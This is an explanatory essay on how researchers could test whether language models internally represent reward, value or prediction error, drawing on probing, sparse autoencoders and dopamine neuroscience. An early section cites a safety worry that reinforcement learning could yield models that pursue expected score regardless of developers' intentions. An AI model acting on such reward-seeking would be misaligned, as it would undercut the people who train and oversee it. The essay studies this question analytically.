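# What would show that a language model internally represents reward or value

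## What are reward, value and prediction error for a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, called the reward, and changes to score better. A value is an estimate of the reward still to come, and a reward prediction error is the difference between the reward the system receives and the reward it predicted. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces these ideas from experiments on animal learning into the computer science of the 1980s, then back into biology in the 1990s, when neuroscientists found dopamine neurons in monkeys whose firing closely resembled a prediction error.

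A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then usually apply reinforcement learning to make its answers more accurate or helpful. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups reported signals inside such models that they named after terms from the mathematics and biology of reward: features that follow prediction errors, "value neurons", "dopamine neurons" and a "value axis".

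The reports matter because some safety researchers worry that reinforcement learning will produce models that choose actions because they expect them to score well, regardless of what the developers wanted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training might favour such a model partly because its single goal applies in every context, and training tends to reinforce patterns that are widely useful. An internal reward signal looks like part of what a reward-seeking model would need, but whether it is depends first on which of several quantities "reward" refers to.

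### The quantities

The theory describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action the environment returns a reward r, a single number. The return G is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The value of a state s is the return to expect on average when starting there and following the policy:

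V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards.

A value is therefore a forecast that assumes a particular way of acting. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game that illustrates this. A player picks Left or Right and comes to either an apple or an orange, for no points. The player then picks Left or Right again, gets some number of points, and the episode ends. In the paper's sample prompt, the first Left leads to the orange, where Right gives 5 points and Left gives none, so Q(orange, Right) = 5 and Q(orange, Left) = 0. V(orange) is 5 for a player who always goes Right at the orange and 2.5 for a player who tosses a coin there, even though the rewards are the same.

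An agent new to the game doesn't know these values and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does so one step at a time. On moving from state s to the next state s′ and collecting reward r, the agent computes the TD error δ (delta) and shifts its old estimate by a fraction α of it:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The error is positive when the step turned out better than the prediction V(s). If γ is zero, future value doesn't count, and δ is r − V(s), the reward received minus the reward predicted. Psychologists know this form from the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning.

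Suppose the player always goes Left and then Right, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starting at zero. The end of the game always has value zero.

| Episode | TD error on reaching the orange | TD error on getting 5 points | V(start) afterwards | V(orange) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1.125 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 4.375 |
| after very many | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |

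In the first episode, the player doesn't expect the points. They raise V(orange), but V(start) stays at zero because the player had already left the start when the points arrived. In the second episode, the orange itself produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 0 = 2.25, one step before the points arrive, and half of that is added to V(start). Eventually the player predicts everything and both errors vanish. If the game then pays 10 points instead of 5, the errors return in the same order: an error of 5 lifts V(orange) to 7.5, and on the next visit an error of 0.9 × 7.5 − 4.5 = 2.25 lifts V(start) from 4.5 to 5.625.

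The top and bottom rows show why researchers can tell reward, value and prediction error apart inside a network only in situations where the three differ. In the first episode, the points produce a reward of 5 and an error of 5, so a signal that jumps at that moment could represent either one. After long practice, the same points still produce a reward of 5, but the error is 0. At the orange, the well-practised player has a reward of 0, a value of 5 and an error of 0.

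The TD error formula also works for any quantity that accumulates, desirable or not. In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, a driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35 minutes. The TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, and the driver can learn from it before getting home. The "reward" in this example is elapsed time. A network could likewise compute TD errors about something unrelated to reward in the everyday sense.

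### Where reward occurs in training and in use

During reinforcement learning a model writes an answer, something else scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the core of the usual algorithms in one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the weights. The last factor is the direction of change that would make answer a more probable, and Ψ is a number for how good the answer was. A positive Ψ pushes the weights towards giving that answer again, a negative Ψ pushes them away from it.

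DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe where such a number comes from in the training of a reasoning model. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A rule compares the final result of a maths problem with the known solution, or a compiler runs the code against test cases, and a further reward of equal weight goes to answers in the right format. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

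Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 answers earn 1 and 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These values have the form of a prediction error, reward minus expectation, scaled by the standard deviation. But the training program computes them outside the network after the model has finished writing, and the model gets no token that contains the result.

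Ringer's essay *Models don't get reward* argues that the model never "sees" the reward, which is only the mechanism that selects its parameters. It compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and predicts that agents built by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Ringer's account of the mechanics holds for the standard set-up, but Turner is making a forecast about motives, which conflicts with Redwood Research's worry.

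For training reward, "the model represents reward" would mean that the network has learned to predict a score it never received. The training procedure doesn't guarantee this, but it could happen, because many weight updates depended on the score and the model may also have read about how developers grade answers.

Some numbers in a training run come from other networks that stand beside the model. When no rule can check an answer, for instance on whether it was helpful, developers train a reward model. As Lambert's chapter on reward models explains, they usually take a language model and attach a small extra layer, a "head", that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher number:

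P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of zero has no special meaning. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used training algorithm, also adds a critic, typically another copy of the language model with a head that predicts the remaining return at every token. Lambert shows that, for language models, the advantage of choosing a token (how much better it is than the average choice at that point) equals the TD error from the formula above. In practice, the critic estimates the two V terms in that formula. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and uses the group's average reward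 instead.

A reward model straightforwardly represents reward, and a critic straightforwardly represents value, because developers gave each an output for that number and trained the output to be accurate. The model whose answers they score has no such output, even if it started from the same weights, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

In-context reward differs because the score is part of the text the model reads. The prompts of Demircan and colleagues contain sentences such as "You get 5 points." *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used conversations in which an assistant rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and the user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. The model's weights stay fixed, so it has to hold whatever it learns from these scores in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Here,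 "the model represents reward" means that some activations carry the latest score, or a forecast of the next one, in a form that later computation can use.

The claim that a model represents the points in its prompt is easier to test, and more modest, than the claim that it represents its training reward. The points need not be related to anything that changed the model's weights. A model might track +1s and −1s much as it tracks the goals in a football report. Demircan and colleagues describe their model, Llama 3 70B, as trained only to predict the next token, in which case it would have had no training reward to learn about.

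In the last case, the text contains no score. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses a grader's verdict on the finished answer as the reward, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Because there are no other rewards, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will go on to finish it correctly. Part of the paper estimates this probability by having the model finish the same fragment several times. If 7 of 10 continuations from just before a paragraph succeed, and 3 of 10 from just after it do, the paragraph has a TD error of −0.4 (with no discounting).

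This satisfies the textbook definition of value. It is also the chance of being right, and most people would call a model's own estimate of that chance its confidence. Jiang and colleagues define value similarly, as the likelihood that the model's ongoing strategy will achieve its goals. The labels deserve some suspicion here because the experimenters decided that a correct answer earns 1. If they had rewarded wrong answers with 1 instead, the "value" would be one minus the same probability, and the same internal signal would predict it equally well with the sign reversed.

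### Looking inside the network

Most of the evidence comes from a few techniques for measuring and altering activations. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Every token has a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. In Llama 3 70B, this vector has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers. Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of this kind of vector. Other researchers often use the word for a unit inside a layer, so neuron counts from different papers may not be comparable.

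A probe is a small predictor trained to estimate some quantity from a model's activations. Xu and colleagues use a two-layer network that predicts the reward from the activation vector at one of the model's layers. A common measure of a probe's success is the AUC, or AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher number than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A high score shows that the probe can extract the information from the activations, but the model itself may not use it.

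Single coordinates are often hard to interpret, because one concept can spread over many of them and one coordinate can take part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to untangle this. It is a second network, which rewrites the residual vector h as a list of features, most of them at zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the list. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + β × (a penalty on the total activity of the features)

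so that it has to rebuild the vector well with few features at a time. Researchers can then check whether any one feature rises and falls with, say, the TD errors of a simulated learner playing the same game.

Another way to find a signal is to subtract averages. Jiang and colleagues take the paragraph in which the assistant first applies a criterion it has already discovered. They average the activations over the tokens after the one that satisfies the criterion and subtract the average over the tokens before it. With the dash criterion, the words after the dash count as high value and the words before it as low. Repeating this over many conversations gives a direction v in activation space. They measure the "value" of new text as the cosine similarity between each token's activations and v, averaged over the tokens.

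The same direction serves for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + c·v

If a larger c makes the model behave as though it were more certain, the direction has some causal influence on behaviour. Ablation instead removes part of the model's activations. Demircan and colleagues set a single SAE feature to zero and put the rebuilt vector back into the model, while Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a layer to zero. Almost any damage can make a network perform worse, so both groups also removed other features or coordinates for comparison.

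## What must be true of an internal state for it to represent reward or value?

Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" to mean a state that carries information about some property and helps explain why the system succeeds or fails. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more loosely, for any vector of activations. In that looser sense, every language model that reads a score represents the score, so the question is already settled. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns the stricter sense into tests for language models.

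### Information, use and error

A network can be divided at one layer into a part that turns the text into an activation vector and a part that turns that vector into an output. Harding says the activations represent a property of the text if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if a vector could at least in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory and expects philosophers to keep debating the details.

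To test for information, researchers train a probe and see whether it predicts the property on new texts. The probe's average loss (its cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts) puts a floor under the information in the activations:

information ≥ uncertainty about the property − the probe's average loss

If a model solves half of its problems, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will solve a given one. A probe that predicts success from the model's activations with an average loss of 0.6 bits then shows that the activations contain at least 0.4 bits of information about success. A probe that predicts poorly shows very little, because a better one might exist.

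Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activations so that no plausible probe can read the property as well as before, leaves the other information alone, and checks whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". In one of Harding's examples, a model has to continue "the man with the children". Before the intervention, it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Once it loses the information about singular and plural, it should give each about 50%. A switch to "was" would also change the output, but it would not be evidence that the model had encoded whether the subject was singular or plural.

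The same reasoning applies to value. In the fruit game, a model that has lost its estimates for Left and Right at the orange should pick them about equally often. If it starts answering "banana", or loses track of which fruit it has reached, the intervention has destroyed something else.

The test for error is to correct the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, if a player avoids the orange because of an estimate that is too low, correcting the estimate should make the player go to the orange.

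*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the conditions on information and use but drops the separate condition that a representation can be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why some philosophers worry about error. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for a mistaken representation. Experimenters usually grade a probe for value by how well it predicts what actually happens, but an agent acts on its forecast, which may be wrong. The informative cases are therefore those in which the internal estimate is wrong and the behaviour still follows it, as when a model skips checking a bad answer that its activations indicate is safe.

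### From belief to value

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for a state that plays the role of a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The paper is about truth, so its requirements need some adjustment to fit value.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly. But many other properties coincide with truth on any convenient set of sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that scored above 80% on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

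Value depends on how the model itself will act, so a representation of value is accurate if it matches how well this particular model does from a given point. Reversing the scoring is a natural counterpart to negation. An experimenter can show the model the same finished solution twice, once under a rule that rewards correct answers and once under a rule that rewards wrong ones. A state that tracks expected reward should flip between the two, while one that tracks correctness should stay the same.

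Coherence, for belief, means respecting logic and probability: a model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. Value has its own consistency condition, known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

If γ is 1 and no points arrive until the end of a solution, the value estimate partway through must equal the average of the estimates that could come next, weighted by their probability. Suppose a model is halfway through and equally likely to continue in either of two ways. If the estimate afterwards is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, the estimate beforehand should be 0.5. An experimenter can check this without grading any answers.

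This is a weak test on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" is about as coherent as "true". Similarly, a forecast of how many words remain in the answer would satisfy the Bellman equation with words in place of reward. The coherence can also come from the probe. Xu and colleagues trained their value probe by minimising squared TD errors along the model's answers, which pushes successive readings into agreement, so any consistency in those readings is partly due to the probe's training.

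Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as partly a matter of usefulness to the researcher. They also report some evidence that truth is not represented uniformly, since its direction in activation space seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might likewise have one value estimate for algebra and an unrelated one for conversation. It would still represent value in each, but a probe trained on algebra could not decode its estimate for conversation.

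Use is the hardest requirement for belief, because a belief's effect depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs but use them differently. The expected effect of value is easier to specify. Other things equal, raising an option's value should make the model more likely to choose it. Confidence has other natural effects, such as hedging, checking the work or giving up on an approach. Value can also play a role in learning. The critic in PPO never chooses a token, but it represents value because its estimates help train the model that does.

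### Why a readable quantity may be unused

A successful probe meets the information condition, but this condition is easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Similarly, if a model's activations preserve the text "You get 5 points" from a prompt, they also preserve anything that can be calculated from it, including the running average of past points and the difference between the latest points and that average. A powerful enough probe could therefore find a "reward prediction error" in a model that never computed one.

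*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much of a result comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. They also built a control task, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

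| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real labels, but the small network did nearly as well on random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A comparable control for the value probe of Xu and colleagues, which is also a small neural network, would give each recurring type of problem a random but fixed "reward" and measure how well the probe learns it.

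Some researchers use a simpler control. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies whether activations predict that generated code will pass its tests, compares its probe with one trained on shuffled pass and fail labels. This comparison can detect a probe that succeeds by luck, but not one that has memorised which kinds of problem the model tends to solve, because shuffling also breaks the link between the kind of problem and the label.

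Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels drops substantially when the probe reads an untrained model, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing* recommends using the best probe available, without artificial limits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline, and selectivity remains a simple way to detect an overly powerful probe.

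Even a perfectly selective probe can find information the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task because it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from one such network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When a similar network started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 60%.

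Language models learn far more from pretraining than those networks did. Their training text includes marked homework, corrected code and arguments that one side lost, so they may well encode the difference between promising and hopeless solutions, whether or not anything later in the network uses it.

A probe can also pick up a mix of information the model uses and information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%,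 and removing random ones flipped 1%. So the probe had found something relevant to behaviour, but labelling its strongest features "the truth features" would be wrong for most of them.

### Why the mathematics does not settle it

A language model is a policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token. In one branch of reinforcement learning, a formula determines a policy from its values and vice versa. Xu and colleagues cite this formula as a reason to look for value neurons, and say that they don't intend it as a proof.

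The formula comes from giving an agent a bonus for keeping its options open. In each state the agent picks probabilities π(a | s) to maximise

Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)]

The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. At the maximum, the bracket must have the same value for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some probability to the action with the larger bracket. Call that common value V(s). Then Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) = V(s), or

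log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Because the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ). This "soft" value includes the bonus, so it differs a little from the ordinary value.

A model's log probabilities determine only the difference Q − V, so they aren't enough to read off its values. Suppose a model at the orange chooses Right with probability 0.9 and Left with 0.1, and τ is 1. If V(orange) is 0, the formula gives Q values of −0.11 and −2.30. If V(orange) is 5, it gives 4.89 and 2.70, which produce the same behaviour.

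Any value function can be made to fit any language model. For example, let V be the number of vowels in the text so far, falling to zero when the text ends. Define Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log π(a | s), and let the reward for each token be Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The model is then an optimal agent for that reward, and V is its value function. Because this construction works for every language model, including one trained only on weather bulletins, it can't be evidence about what any of them computes.

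Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this claim, which are that the training texts are near-optimal demonstrations by experts and that each token leads to exactly one next state. Under these assumptions, the model's logits (its scores for the next token before they become probabilities) are the Q values for a particular way of inferring rewards from behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026) also equates the two, calling the logits "inherently the soft Q-functions".

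The logits determine one V, τ log Σ exp(logit/τ). Adding 100 to every logit at some position adds 100 to this V but changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Next-token training therefore gives no reason to expect this V to track success. A score derived from the logits may still be useful for ranking answers, but it measures how closely an answer resembles the training text, so its usefulness depends on the quality of that text.

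A similar result comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on human preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a common objective: maximise the reward r(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x, minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from a reference model π_ref. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

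where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers. The remaining term, β times the log ratio of the probabilities the two models give the answer, is the "implicit reward". With β = 0.1, an answer three times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.11, and one a fifth as probable has −0.16. DPO adjusts the weights to give preferred answers a higher implicit reward than rejected ones.

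Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the network "represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward", and Lambert agrees that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core". They have a point, because DPO fits the log ratio between the trained network's probabilities and a reference network's to human preferences, and that ratio can then score new answers much as a reward model would. But computing the score requires running both networks on the same answer and subtracting their log probabilities, and the trained network has no access to the reference network.

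The log ratio between any two language models with the same vocabulary defines an implicit reward. For example, if one model is fine-tuned on recipes and another on court rulings, the log ratio between them defines a reward for which the recipe model is exactly the best possible adaptation of the court-rulings model. With a different reference model, the recipe model would have a different implicit reward. Neither reward need correspond to any variable inside the recipe model.

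### What behaviour can and can't show

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and showed that several reward functions can fit the same optimal policy. In the simplest case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.

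The fruit game has less trivial examples. With γ still at 0.9, we could give the player 1.8 points for reaching the orange and take away 2 points for either choice there. Choosing Right at the orange would then earn 3 points, and choosing Left would lose 2. The best choices stay the same and the game is still worth 4.5 points from the start, because the 2-point loss comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which cancels the gain. But V(orange) drops from 5 to 3. Someone who only sees the player go Left and then Right can't tell which version is being played, so they can't know whether a probe at the orange should find 5 or 3.

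Researchers narrow the choice with assumptions. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) infers a reward for a model trained on human feedback by attaching a linear layer to the base model's activations and adjusting it until its scores account for the trained model's outputs. The resulting reward can describe what training encouraged well, but a layer that the researchers added produces it.

If a model's preferences are never circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then some utility scale fits its choices, because we can number the options from worst to best. The existence of such a scale is therefore evidence only that the choices are consistent. A scale is more informative when it has few adjustable parameters and predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

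Murthy, Zhao and colleagues did this for politeness in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025). They described a speaker who privately rates a friend's cake from one to five stars, and asked language models which of eight phrases the speaker would use. They then fitted weights for three goals: being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. On held-out data, the fitted weights gave about half the prediction error of random weights. The weights also shifted as expected when the prompt told the model to be informative or to make someone feel good.

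That is decent evidence that the models trade honesty against kindness in a stable way, and it may be enough for predicting what a chatbot will say about a cake. It doesn't show that the network stores three utilities and adds them up. The fit used only the models' answers, and a model that had learned how tactful people write could give the same ones. Still, fitted utilities give researchers something specific to look for in the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein argue more generally for looking inside language models, because their behaviour is more limited than people's but we have nearly complete access to their internals, whereas our access to the human brain is poor.

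### Five claims, and what would refute them

A paper that reports a reward signal in a language model may be making any of five claims. This section lists them roughly in order of how much evidence they need. A later claim can be true without all the earlier ones, since a model could choose by value without ever computing a prediction error.

1. Success is decodable. The activations contain enough information to predict whether the model will succeed. The claim fails if the probe does no better than chance on new problems, or if it learns random labels just as well. If a predictor that sees only the length and topic of the question does equally well, the probe may have found nothing more than which questions are easy.

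2. The model uses an estimate of its success. Some behaviour depends on that estimate, such as whether the model checks its work or abandons an approach. Evidence against this would be behaviour that stays the same after the experimenter has removed the information. The experimenter has to train a fresh probe to confirm the removal, because, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) found, ablating the direction that a probe reads does not remove what the probe read.

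3. A signal has the form of a reward prediction error. It rises when the reward beats the prediction, falls when the reward is disappointing, and responds in the same way to all fully predicted rewards, whatever their size (a set of axioms makes this exact). Suppose the game has paid 5 points a hundred times running, then pays 10 points for another hundred rounds. If the signal is still twice as large at the end of the second run as at the end of the first, it is following the reward and the claim is false.

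4. The signal drives learning. Under the TD rule with α = 0.5, artificially adding 2 to the error should raise the next estimate by 1. If later estimates and choices take no notice of the change, the signal may look like an error but it isn't teaching anything. For a model with fixed weights, this claim concerns what it learns within a single text.

5. The quantity moves choice. The model picks an option because it predicts more reward from it. If an experimenter raises the predicted reward of one option, the model should pick that option more often, even if it is the wrong answer by ordinary standards. The claim fails if the change only makes the model sound more certain. It also fails if, under a rule that pays for mistakes, the signal favours the wrong answer and the model goes on giving the right one.

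## How much does a close match to a prediction-error curve prove?

Neuroscientists have argued for nearly thirty years about whether dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error. The argument began with an unusually good match between recordings and the TD formula. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys' midbrains. In one task, a monkey learned to reach for a lever when a small light came on and got a drop of fruit juice for doing so. The paper's main figure shows the same neuron in three situations.

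| Situation | What the neuron does | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | Burst of firing at the juice | Positive at the juice |
| After training, light and then juice | Burst at the light, no change at the juice | Positive at the light, zero at the juice |
| After training, light and then no juice | Burst at the light, then a drop below the usual firing rate when the juice was due | Positive at the light, negative when the juice was due |

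As in the fruit game, the error moves from the reward to the event that predicts it. It stays at the light because the monkey has no cue for when the light will come on. The drop in the last row is the most informative result because nothing happened in the room at that moment. It came more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice.

The original article reports that 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons responded to appetitive stimuli such as a morsel of apple or a drop of juice. It gives this figure for those responses alone, before describing the effects of training. Dudhabhate and Costa apply the figure to the whole pattern, including the drop in firing. On either reading, 20 to 45% of the neurons did not show the response in question.

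The match also relied on a generous assumption about time, because the model gives the light a separate adjustable weight for every moment after it comes on. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. When juice came half a second late, the neurons' firing dropped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. When juice came half a second early, firing rose but didn't drop at the usual time. The simplest version of the model predicts a drop in both cases, since juice is still predicted at the usual time. A modeller can fix this by adding the assumption that early juice cancels the prediction.

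### Blocking and conditioned inhibition

The three patterns are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which dopamine neurons come to respond to anything that regularly precedes juice. Researchers can test this explanation with a procedure called blocking, which provides two stimuli that precede juice equally often but differ in prediction error.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, first taught monkeys that picture A brings juice and picture B doesn't. They then showed A together with a new picture X, and B together with a new picture Y, and gave juice after both pairs. The Rescorla–Wagner model subtracts the combined prediction of all the stimuli present, a feature that the review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) calls a summed error. If the juice is worth 1, A already has a value of 1 and the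 other pictures have none:

error after A and X = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0

error after B and Y = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1

Y should therefore gain value and X shouldn't, even though the monkeys saw each equally often before juice. The researchers then showed X and Y alone, without juice.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent licking in anticipation | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Neurons activated by the picture, out of 85 | 16 | 55 |
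| Neurons that dropped when no juice followed, out of 85 | 1 | 30 |

No neuron responded only to X. Of the 16 that responded to both pictures, 13 had also responded to B before it ever came with juice, so they were probably reacting to B's resemblance to a rewarding picture. The monkeys looked at all four pictures, so they probably noticed X. Early in the training with pairs, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the juice after B and Y, compared with 9 of 38 after A and X.

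This is strong evidence that pairing with juice isn't enough, but it isn't specific to the TD error. Any theory in which X gets no credit because A already accounts for the juice predicts the same result.

Conditioned inhibition tests how neurons respond to a stimulus that predicts no reward. A monkey learns that picture A predicts juice, except when picture X appears with it. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) calls this a "stringent" test and reports that dopamine neurons' firing didn't drop when X appeared and no juice followed, but rose strongly when juice did follow. This rules out the possibility that these neurons respond to a stimulus as a predictor of reward just because it appeared alongside one.

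The neurons' responses only partly fit the prediction-error formula. For the combined prediction of A and X to be zero, X must have a value of −1. Juice after X alone then gives an error of 1 − (−1) = 2, in line with the strong response. But no juice after X alone gives an error of 0 − (−1) = 1, so the neurons should fire when nothing happens, and they don't. One could reasonably reply that a prediction of juice can't go below zero, since an animal can't receive less than no juice, but that changes the formula.

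### Why rival signals also fit

Many later studies correlate a brain signal with the prediction errors of a simulated learner, and researchers do the same with features inside language models. But prediction errors are calculated from rewards and values, so a signal that carries only reward or only value will usually correlate with the error too.

Take a signal that carries value and nothing else. Suppose no reward arrives on the steps being studied and γ is 1, so that δ = V′ − V, where V is the value before a step and V′ the value after it. Let V and V′ have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ (rho) with each other. Then:

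covariance of V′ and δ = σ² − ρσ² = σ²(1 − ρ)

variance of δ = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

To get the correlation, we divide the covariance by the two standard deviations:

corr(V′, δ) = σ²(1 − ρ) / [σ × σ√(2(1 − ρ))] = √((1 − ρ)/2)

If ρ is 0.5, the correlation is also 0.5. Over 50 independent steps, that gives a t statistic of 4, which would pass any ordinary significance test even though the signal contains no prediction error. The correlation rises to 0.71 when successive values are unrelated (ρ = 0) and falls to 0.22 when value changes slowly (ρ = 0.9).

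Fitting the signal to the old value V and the new value V′ together can distinguish a TD error from a value signal, which a single correlation with the TD error δ cannot do. A TD error rises with the new value and falls with the old one, so its weights on the two should be equal in size and opposite in sign. A value signal should have a weight of about zero on the old value.

Plain reward is an even closer rival in some tasks. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, asked how much it matters if researchers who analyse brain scans assume the wrong learning rate. For rewards drawn independently from a distribution that never changes, the correlation between the errors of a learner with rate α₁ and those of a learner with rate α₂ is

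(α₁ + α₂)√((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / [2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)]

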